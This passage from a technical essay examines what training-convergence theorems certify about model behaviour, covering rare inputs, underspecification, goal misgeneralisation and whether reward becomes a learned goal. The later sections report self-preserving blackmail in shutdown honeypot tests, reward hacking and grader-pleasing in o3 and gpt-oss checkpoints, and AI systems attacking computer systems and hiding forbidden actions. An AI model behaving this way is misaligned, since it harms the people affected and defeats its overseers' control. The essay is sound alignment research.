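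The Pythia models also look less settled when small differences compound over a whole text. Kishino and colleagues found that, late in training, checkpoints 1,000 updates apart had a KL divergence of roughly 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte. Even 0.01 bits per byte adds up to nearly 10 bits over a text of average length (972 bytes), so a text generated by one checkpoint is typically about 800 times as probable under that checkpoint as under the other.

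### Rare inputs under a small average loss

If losses are never negative, an average loss of L means that the loss on an input of frequency q is at most L/q. For L = 0.001 and q = 10⁻⁶, that limit is 1,000. With cross-entropy loss, the model could then give the correct answer a probability as low as e^(−1000), so the average loss certifies essentially nothing about that input.

A service that answers a billion queries a day would receive such an input about 1,000 times a day, if queries follow the training distribution. To guarantee that the model gives the correct answer to that input at least half the time, the average loss would have to be below about 0.0000007. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1, measuring it that precisely would take around two trillion test examples.

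Rare inputs can also take far longer to learn. Suppose a model has a separate weight for each input, and each weight follows the logistic equation above. An input of frequency q supplies only a share q of the average gradient, so its weight satisfies

w + e^w = qt + 1.

For an input with frequency q, the model reaches a 99% probability of the correct answer at t ≈ 103/q. That is about 200 for an input that makes up half the data and about 100 million for one with frequency 10⁻⁶. Throughout this time, the rare input adds less than 10⁻⁶ to the average loss. Real networks share weights between inputs, so training on common inputs can speed up or slow down learning on rare ones.

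Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions for infrequent tokens differed more between seeds at the end of training than at the start. A finite data set may also leave out a rare input. With a million independent examples, an input of frequency 10⁻⁶ has a 37% chance of never appearing. If it never appears, the empirical risk places no constraint on the model's output for it (the next section covers such inputs).

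### From a parameter limit to a behavioural guarantee

Suppose a theorem shows that the parameters converge to a finite limit. For greedy decoding, the limit's behaviour transfers to the trained model under these conditions:

- The deployed parameters are within a known distance d of the limit.
- For every prompt and partial response considered, moving from the limit to the deployed parameters changes each token's score by at most K·d, for some known constant K.
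- For a share 1 − s of prompts in the training distribution, the limit model's response has the desired property, and at every step of that response its top score exceeds the next by more than 2K·d.

On those prompts, the trained model's first token matches the limit model's. Both models then have the same input for the second token, which also matches, and so on to the end. Responses of any length are therefore identical, so the trained model has the desired property on at least a share 1 − s of prompts. To guarantee the property on every prompt with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ or more, s must be below 10⁻⁶. If the theorem allows several limits, the conditions must hold for all of them.

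If the model samples its tokens, the length of the response matters instead of the gap between scores. If the probability of any set of next tokens differs from its value at the limit by at most η at each step, the probability of any set of T-token responses differs by at most T·η. For T = 1,000 and η = 0.00001, this bound is one percentage point.

By itself, an almost-sure convergence theorem guarantees that d will eventually be small enough, but not when. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks* (2019) notes that nearby parameters give nearby functions on bounded inputs, but the constant K can be large and can differ between solutions that behave identically. For the model abx with inputs between −1 and 1, K is about 1.4 near a = b = 1 and about 1,000 near a = 1,000, b = 0.001, so a run that approaches the second solution must get roughly 700 times closer to its limit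 for the same guarantee.

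## Behaviour on inputs that training did not cover

The guarantees in the previous section apply to prompts from the training distribution. If a network can represent two models that give the same outputs on every training input, a theorem about only the loss does not determine which one training will produce, even if they behave very differently on other inputs.

Training data leave a rigid model less freedom on inputs they did not cover. If a model has to be a straight line, two exact data points determine its output everywhere. But this certificate comes from assuming that a line is the right shape, and large networks can fit the same data in many ways.

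### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, as in the two-weight example from the section on constant steps. In every training example the two features are equal, and the target is their shared value. Feature 1 might be how accurate an answer is, and feature 2 how accurate it looks to a human rater, if the raters made no mistakes during training. Then "copy feature 1", "copy feature 2" and many mixtures of the two all fit the data.

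As in the earlier example, gradient descent brings the sum of the weights to 1 and never changes their difference. From (0, 0) the weights end at (0.5, 0.5), and from (1, −0.5) they end at (1.25, −0.25). Both models have zero training loss. On the new input (1, 0), the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.25. Copying feature 1 would give 1, and copying feature 2 would give 0.

If each weight starts at an independent standard normal value, the outputs for (1, 0) have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71 across runs, and about 24% of them are negative. Starting values a hundred times smaller reduce the standard deviation to 0.007. More data of the same kind would not reduce this variation, and every run would score perfectly on a held-out test set with equal features.

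A few examples with unequal features are enough to change the limit, but they may not change the model that a finite run produces. Suppose 99.9% of examples have input (1, 1), 0.1% have input (1, 0), and the target is always 1. The only minimum is now w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, so a theorem that guarantees convergence to the minimum certifies the answer 1 on the input (1, 0). With exact gradients, a step size of 0.1 and a start at (0, 0), the weights get close to (0.5, 0.5) within a few dozen updates, and the loss falls to about 0.000125. The answer on (1, 0) is then about 0.5, and raising it to 0.95 takes about 46,000 more updates.

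### Theorems about which solution training selects

Implicit-bias theorems identify which solution an algorithm reaches when many solutions fit the data. The standard result concerns least squares with a linear model w · x that has more weights than training examples and can fit them all exactly. The gradient on an example is (w · x − y)x, a multiple of that example's input, so the total change in the weights is always a linear combination of the training inputs.

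Any two exact solutions give the same output on every training input, so the difference between them is at right angles to all of those inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, training reaches the exact solution closest to the starting weights. If the weights start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The argument covers both SGD and full gradient descent, provided the run converges to an exact fit.

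This theorem also gives the model's answers to new inputs. We can split a new input into a combination of training inputs and a remainder at right angles to them. The data determine the model's response to the combination, and the starting weights determine its response to the remainder. For example,

(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5).

The first part contributes 0.5 in both runs. The second contributes 0 in the run from (0, 0) and 0.75 in the run from (1, −0.5), so the answers are 0.5 and 1.25. A developer who knows the starting weights can therefore certify behaviour outside the training distribution.

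The certified behaviour may not be what the developer wanted, because the smallest-norm solution depends on the units of measurement. If we record feature 2 in units ten times smaller, the training input (1, 1) becomes (1, 10). Gradient descent from zero then ends at weights of about 0.01 and 0.099. The model outputs about 0.01 when only feature 1 is present and 0.99 when only feature 2 is, so it relies almost entirely on feature 2 instead of equally on both.

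The model's output on inputs that training did not cover also depends on the optimiser. Adam without memory uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves both weights by the same amount even if the features have different scales. On the rescaled data it moves the weights towards w₁ = w₂ = 1/11, so the model's output when only feature 1 is present is 0.09 instead of 0.01.

Writing the same function in a different form can have a larger effect. In the example with equal features, the model could instead predict u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, where training adjusts u₁ and u₂. Each update then multiplies both parameters by the same number, which preserves their ratio rather than their difference. From u₁ = 0.1 and u₂ = 0.01, training ends with u₁² ≈ 0.99, so the model's output is close to feature 1. A plain linear model that starts with the same function, at weights 0.01 and 0.0001, and trains on the same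 data ends with weights of about 0.505 and 0.495.

For networks, the theory covers some special cases. Very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime are almost linear in their parameters, so the closest-solution argument approximately applies to them. For linear classifiers on separable data, the direction of the weights tends to the maximum-margin separator, as in the previous section. These results do not identify the solution that a language model reaches after several stages of training with Adam. AISI's list of research problems includes determining which optimisers and architectures most strongly favour helpful or deceptive behaviour. AISI describes a worst case in which a model behaves exactly like an aligned one during training and pursues harmful goals after deployment.

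### Runs that differ only in their random seed

When no theorem identifies which solution training will reach, we can train the same network many times and see how much the results vary. They can vary because the training distribution does not determine a unique solution, a problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Later experiments have used enough random seeds to show how the solutions are distributed.

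In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move", the correct output is "Does my unicorn move?" A model can get this right by moving either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary verb to the front. For "The dog that can swim has eaten", the first rule correctly gives "Has the dog that can swim eaten?", while the second gives "Can the dog that swim has eaten?" Every question in the training data was compatible with both rules, although other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. On a test that separated the rules, a model that always moved the main auxiliary would score 100%, and one that always moved the first auxiliary would score 0%.

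Zhao and colleagues trained 80 runs in each setting. When 90% of the other sentences favoured the correct rule, most three-layer models scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. The extra capacity of six-layer models made each one more consistent, but results still differed between runs, with most scoring 100% and some scoring 0%. Even when all of the other sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs learned the wrong one.

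The same split appeared in models trained to do addition. Zhao and colleagues trained models from 200 seeds at each size on problems of up to length 35. Once training had converged, they tested the models at length 40. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. One-layer models were perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but none generalised to length 40, so in their case the architecture determined the outcome for every seed.

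Such clusters may not show up in the training loss. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and continued training each copy on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. But on the multiple-choice test MMLU, one group of models scored close to 0% because they had not learned the answer format, while another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B had no failing group. The training data included multiple-choice questions, so the result concerns a skill with little weight in the average loss, not a wholly new type of input.

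The random seed also affects when a model learns a skill. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes on a task that required continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Successful runs learned it at widely varying points in training, usually in an abrupt jump. Copying attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it recovered most of the improvement. The jump therefore reflected a specific change inside the model, one that would barely affect the average loss over all text.

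Ten successes in ten runs are weaker evidence than they may seem, because ten independent runs would all succeed about 5% of the time even if the failure rate were 26%. For 80 successes in 80 runs, the corresponding failure rate is 3.7%. A developer who can afford only one run of a large model has to estimate its failure rate from smaller models, but Zhao and colleagues found that the distribution of outcomes can change abruptly with size.

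Another option is to train several models and keep the one that does best on an additional test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines this strategy for certified robustness, the share of test inputs on which a program can prove that small changes to the input leave the model's answer unchanged. The correlation between models' scores on one test set and their scores on a second was at least 96.6% for models trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for models trained on the Mars Frost data set. The model with the best score may therefore only have been lucky on the first test, even though the proof for each tested input is valid.

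### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is an attempt to predict which of several solutions learning will favour. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment needs a theory of this kind because most alignment methods shape the training data and affect the model's internal structure only indirectly.

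Most of the theory's results concern Bayesian inference. This starts with a prior distribution over parameters and multiplies the weight of each setting w by exp(−n · ℓ(w)), where ℓ(w) is its average loss on n examples. The posterior probability of a region of parameter space depends on both how well its parameters fit the data and how many of them fit nearly as well as the best. Near a solution u, the total weight Z satisfies

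−ln Z ≈ n · ℓ(u) + λ(u) · ln n.

The number λ is the local learning coefficient. Up to logarithmic factors, the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ. With one parameter and loss x², these parameters form an interval of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With loss x⁴, the interval is wider, 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Solutions in flatter basins have lower coefficients and count as simpler in the theory.

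Now compare a simple solution u with a more complex solution v that fits the data better. The log-odds in favour of u are roughly

(λ(v) − λ(u)) · ln n − n · (ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)).

Suppose the coefficients differ by 50 and the losses by 0.001. With 100,000 examples, the log-odds are 476 in favour of the simple solution, so the posterior is concentrated almost entirely on it. The preference reverses at about 670,000 examples, and with a million the log-odds are 309 in favour of the more complex, more accurate solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are concerned about cases in which the simple solution is a misaligned shortcut and the complex one is what the developers intended. Training could then produce the shortcut even if the data uniquely specify the intended behaviour.

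Two solutions that agree on all the training data can still differ on inputs that training did not cover. In that case, the formula's loss term is zero, and the odds in favour of the simpler solution grow like n raised to the difference in λ. With a difference of 1, a million examples give odds of about a million to one, ignoring constants. More data of the same kind strengthen the preference for the simpler solution, even if the developers wanted the other one.

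In the equal-features model, every exact solution has the same coefficient, 1/2, so only the prior can make one more probable than another. With a standard normal prior and plenty of data, the posterior for the answer to (1, 0) has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. Gradient descent from standard normal starting weights produces the same distribution.

This agreement relies on the model being linear. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones under the posterior. To apply the theory to a training run, they have to assume that the solutions SGD tends to reach after more updates resemble those most probable under the posterior after more examples. Their main evidence is a 2025 study in which Carroll and co-authors trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The runs first approached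 a general solution, then converged to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated coefficient. The theory predicts this order, but the evidence comes from a single artificial setting.

The grammar experiment is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis. If the two rules fit the data equally well and had clearly different coefficients, the posterior would put almost all its weight on one of them, but training on identical data produced both. The coefficients might be nearly equal, or each run may have stayed near the first good solution it reached, as SGD with small steps can do when a high barrier separates two minima. The posterior formula compares the sizes of the two basins but does not account for the time needed to move between them.

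### How far alignment training carries over

Training cannot cover every situation a model will meet after deployment, so developers need to know how well good behaviour carries over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with "honeypot" tests, which place an AI agent in a fictional dilemma where it could do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes acted unethically in these tests. Most of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that in agentic situations the models reverted to patterns from pre-training, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

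They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several data sets and measured how often it misbehaved across three honeypots:

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
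| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data contained only conversations in which a user faced the dilemma, so they differed much more from the test than the synthetic honeypots did. Training on the advice data also produced the best overall score on a broader automated audit. The quality of the responses was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, a document describing its intended values and behaviour, the misalignment rate was 19%.

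A low score on a test similar to the training data was a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although this material did not target the test scenarios. In runs on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

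Earlier training can also determine how a model generalises from the same fine-tuning data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different synthetic documents, then fine-tuned both on the same statements of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. This resembles the equal-features example, where the data fix one combination of weights and the starting point determines the rest, though here the developers chose the starting point deliberately.

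Li and colleagues applied the same method to a safety problem. They first trained models on documents that explained how an AI should think about its own replacement, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations. The rate of misaligned behaviour in agentic tests fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, this second method matched the first on Qwen3-32B.

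Some fixes also carry over to other models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced these problems on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer behavioural audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

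Unwanted behaviour can also carry over. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Engels and Nanda traced blackmail and confusion about dates in a version of Gemini largely to the "teacher" model that had written its training responses. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with a different teacher's removed these behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the remaining data transmit the behaviour, so a developer cannot certify its absence by checking the data for obvious examples of it.

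Kutasov and colleagues warn that even a 0% misalignment rate on their tests does not guarantee safety in every situation, and that they cannot fully explain why their methods work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at the same company, Anthropic, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. It is also becoming harder to find out why a model behaved well or badly, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

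## Inferring objectives or values from the limit of training

Convergence theorems describe parameters, losses, gradients, returns and policies. None of the theorems in earlier sections is about a goal that the trained model itself has. To infer a claim like "this model wants reward" from such a theorem, we need a definition that relates a learned objective to something the theorem describes.

### Behavioural and mechanistic definitions

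Under a behavioural definition, a policy's objective is a reward function that its actions optimise. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses such a definition. It distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward the designer trains the policy on, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the policy appears to optimise in a new environment.

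To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of a recorded sequence of actions τ. In one, an agent pursues some reward function R from a list of candidates. In the other, a device follows a fixed rule and has no goal. The first explanation gives the actions the probability

P(τ) = sum over R of P(τ | R) · P(R),

and the second uses the same formula with rules in place of rewards. The policy counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher. In a small grid, one policy learned to reach a fixed square and kept walking there after the goal had moved. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that this policy was an agent. Another policy got stuck when its starting square changed, and its probability was 7%. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that it is hard to choose a sensible prior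 P(R).

Under a mechanistic definition, a model has an objective only if something inside it represents a goal and that representation drives its choices. A chess program that scores positions and searches for moves leading to high scores has an objective in this sense. Alignment researchers call it mesa-optimisation when training produces a model that runs its own optimisation process. Langosco and colleagues treat this as a separate question from whether a policy pursues the wrong goal in the behavioural sense, because a policy can do that without running any such process.

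The two definitions can give different results. A lookup table with the best move for every chess position has winning as a behavioural objective, even though it doesn't evaluate or search for anything. Conversely, a model might contain a representation of a goal that affects its actions only in situations that training never included.

The essay *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* tries to connect objectives directly to the limit of training. Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, so the essay calls a quantity built from the gradient the algorithm's "true objective". A run that ends at a global minimum then does no better on the true objective than one that ends at a local minimum with higher loss. A later note on the essay acknowledges that its formula for this quantity is wrong. A corrected formula would still describe the training algorithm rather than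 the network, which, as the essay points out, need not be an optimiser.

### Reward functions with the same optimal policy

Suppose training converges exactly to an optimal policy and we adopt the behavioural definition. We then have to infer a reward function from the policy, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

Ng and Russell characterised the possible answers in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published in 2000. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. Then π is optimal if and only if, for every state and action,

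Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a).

If every reward is zero, both sides of each inequality are zero, so all the inequalities hold. The zero reward function is therefore compatible with any behaviour. As Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observing the same agent in more environments never rules out the zero reward function.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour leaves two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity concerns only how we write the reward function down. For example, doubling every reward or adding 1 to all of them leaves the agent's choices the same in every environment. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in the environment we observed but different behaviour optimal in some other environment.

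Some reward functions that always recommend the same behaviour look very different from each other. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, study the change

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state, γ is now the discount factor, and Φ is any function of the state that is zero where episodes end. When we add up the discounted rewards over an episode, each Φ cancels with the one from the next step. Only −Φ of the starting state is left, and no action can affect that, so the optimal policies stay the same.

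For example, suppose a corridor has squares 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the agent can move left or right. Reaching a coin on square 3 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, let Φ be 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0 on the four squares. Every step to the right, including the step onto the coin, has a new reward of 0. A step left earns −0.19 from square 2 and −0.171 from square 1. The first reward function seems to describe an agent that wants a coin, and the second an agent that dislikes moving left and gets nothing from the coin, but both agents always move right.

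Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much an optimal policy reveals in a single environment. A second reward function R₂ has the same optimal actions if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. To construct such a reward function, we can give each state any value we like, choose the reward for its optimal action to match that value, and give the other actions anything lower. With 100 states, four actions and one optimal action in each state, the policy imposes 300 inequalities on 400 average rewards and no equations. It therefore does not fix the size of any reward, or even the ratio between two of them.

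A stochastic policy reveals more about the reward, because its probabilities show how strongly it favours one action over another. In the three-response example from the section on fine-tuning, the optimum at β = 1 changed the log-probabilities of A, B and C by −0.52, 0.48 and 2.48. These changes differ from one another by the same amounts as the rewards, which were 0, 1 and 3. For problems with many steps and an entropy bonus, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

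However, this method assigns a reward to any policy, whether or not the policy has a goal. Any policy π that gives every response a positive probability is exactly the KL-regularised optimum for the reward r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This is true even of a model with random weights, so the existence of such a reward is no evidence that a model has an objective.

All of this assumes that we know how well the policy pursues its goal. Without that knowledge, we cannot tell even the sign of the reward, because a planner that maximises R and a planner that minimises −R choose the same actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that we cannot uniquely split a policy into a planning method and a reward, however many environments we observe it in. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either.

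A convergence theorem supplies one such split, since it states that the policy is optimal for the training reward. But a trained policy is only approximately optimal, and other splits may better predict its behaviour in new situations. The assumed planning method also matters in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of how people act led to large errors in the rewards inferred for them.

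### A grid with a coin and a wall

Adding a side square above square 1 of the corridor shows how experimental ambiguity affects a trained model. The agent starts on square 0. In training, the coin is always on square 3, against the right wall, and an episode ends when the agent reaches the coin or the wall.

Now compare two reward functions. "Reach the coin" pays 1 for arriving at the coin, and "reach the right wall" pays 1 for arriving on square 3. In training they give the same reward for every possible move, so they have the same optimal policy and the same value for every square. They come apart if the coin moves to the side square:

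| Agent's square | Best move in training, for either reward | Value in training | Best move for the coin, after it moves | Best move for the wall, after the coin moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 0.81 | right | right |
| 1 | right | 0.90 | up | right |
| 2 | right | 1.00 | left | right |

From square 0, a policy that pursues the coin now earns 0.9 on the coin reward, and a policy that pursues the wall earns 0.

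The optimal policy in training is unique, and the theorems for tabular Q-learning and REINFORCE guarantee convergence to it. But they don't determine what the agent does when the coin is in the side square, because each state includes the coin's position and training covered only one position. In a table, the entries for the other positions would keep their initial values. A network that takes a picture of the grid as input will produce some output for the new picture, but the training reward didn't favor either of the two goals.

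### Experiments on goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues ran a larger version of this test in 2021 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They trained the agent with PPO on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

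A success rate alone could have hidden the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment of the same design, in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels still collected the coin in 59% of test levels. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

"Run right" and "run to the wall" also explain the behaviour in ordinary levels equally well, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached one. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to its estimates. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the same reward. Someone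 searching this system for a representation of its goal might have found the critic's high values near the wall and predicted the wrong behaviour from them.

When two proxies fit the training data equally well, the network's built-in tendencies determine which one it learns. In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. The results were consistent across random seeds, unlike those of the grammar experiment in the previous section.

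More varied training often fixed the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

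Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a small amount of variation may not be enough. Suppose that in a share α of training levels, pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's true reward, and that in all other levels any optimal policy for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Returns lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if training guarantees only an expected return within ε of the maximum, and α is at most ε, then some policy meets the guarantee and still pursues the proxy in every level.

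If the coin is in the side square in a fraction α of the grid's training levels, a policy that always heads for the wall falls short of the optimum by 0.9α. Exact convergence to the optimum rules out this policy for any α above zero, but a guarantee of coming within 0.01 of the optimum rules it out only if α is above about 1.1%.

The remedy Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. Against the wall-seeking policy, the adversary would put the coin in the side square every time, and the shortfall would be 0.9. They prove that if a policy's worst-case shortfall is within ε of the lowest achievable, its expected return is within ε of the maximum on every distribution of levels. This guarantee is stronger than convergence on a fixed distribution, but it covers only levels that the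 adversary can generate and in which the reward is correct. In their maze experiments, existing methods of this type misgeneralised less often than standard training, but did not always find a policy that met the theorem's condition.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralisation with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a language model misbehave broadly. The subject can be harmful advice or something as innocuous as unpopular tastes in art. The goals that training failed to separate are harder to name here than the two in CoinRun, because nobody listed "behave badly in general" beforehand as a rival explanation of the data.

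### The dispute over reward as a goal

Reward itself is a candidate for the learned objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. This definition is behavioural, so it applies even if the agent has no internal representation of reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment.

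Turner argues, in part, that convergence theorems do not apply to real agents "even in spirit". Turner considers value iteration, an algorithm that spreads the value of a reward backwards through a table until every earlier state reflects it. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent that followed this table would have to travel there. But the theorems assume unlimited exploration, and real agents do not try every action.

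That is true of a robot or an assistant that acts continuously in the world, but not in general. The finite-horizon theorem for REINFORCE may apply to a simulated task or a prompt that developers can restart as often as they like, but it won't cover a reward button missing from the training environment.

Turner also argues that selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce a model that values reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Turner allows that trained agents may value reward to some extent, but does not expect it to be their main motive.

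One reply is that reward does not always match task completion in training, because graders make mistakes. A capable model that chooses whatever it expects the grader to reward will then score higher than one that tries to do the task, and gradient descent favours policies that score higher. The two-action example from the section on reinforcement learning shows roughly how strong this pressure is. Suppose the two actions are "please the grader" and "do the task", and the first starts with a probability of 1% and earns 0.01 more on average. With a step size of 0.1, its probability takes about 54,000 updates to reach one half. If the grader never makes a mistake, the difference in reward is zero and there is no pressure either way.

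This seems to me the most serious objection to Turner's view, because real graders are imperfect.

It shows which policy scores higher, but not which one training will find. A model could also exploit a grader's mistakes through many separate habits, such as flattering users or writing code for particular tests, without any general tendency to seek reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for that general tendency. The experiment fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents that lead it to believe the grader rewards behaviour that conflicts with what users or developers want. It then measures how often the model sides with each.

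Checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and this tendency grew during training. The method also identified a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward. That version's average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

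These results count against Turner's expectation, at least for language models that already know what graders are. The test is close to Turner's definition because it makes the model choose between the grader's approval and what people want. It does not show why a model sides with the grader. The model might represent reward as a goal, or it might have learned to defer to whoever is checking its work.

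Another objection to Turner is that nobody would use reinforcement learning if convergence theorems didn't hold to a reasonable degree, since developers put reward in a certain place and agents learn to go there. This success is good evidence that training often produces high reward in the training environments. But the CoinRun agent also went where its reward was during training, and nobody could tell from that whether it was pursuing the coin. Methods can also work for reasons the theorems don't capture, as with the popular algorithms that omit the discount factor from their updates.

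A third objection is that a method that does not model the environment can still train a network that does. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and on each turn there is a 1% chance that they swap. REINFORCE can train a network with no memory to pull the better lever, but after a swap that network keeps pulling the same one until further training changes its weights. If the network instead receives its past actions and rewards as input, it can learn during training to switch levers after a swap, and can still do so once its weights are frozen.

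A failure is four times as likely if the levers have swapped, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, three failures in a row raise them to 64 to 99 and four raise them to 256 to 99. A swap is then more likely than not, so the network's best policy is to switch after the fourth failure. A theorem that guaranteed convergence to the optimal policy would certify this behaviour, even though REINFORCE never estimates the chance of a swap.

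The example shows that a simple training method doesn't always produce a simple model. It doesn't show that the network values reward in Turner's sense, because pulling the better lever is both the task and the way to get reward. The network also responds to the numbers in its input, which matched the reward during training, so it would follow false numbers if someone fed it them after deployment.

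### A unique optimal policy and full coverage

In the most favourable case, the theorem's assumptions hold, the run gets close enough to its limit, every state has a single optimal action, and training covers every state the model will ever meet. The theorem then certifies the model's behaviour in all those states. It also certifies a class of objectives, made up of all the reward functions that satisfy Skalse and colleagues' condition for the model's policy.

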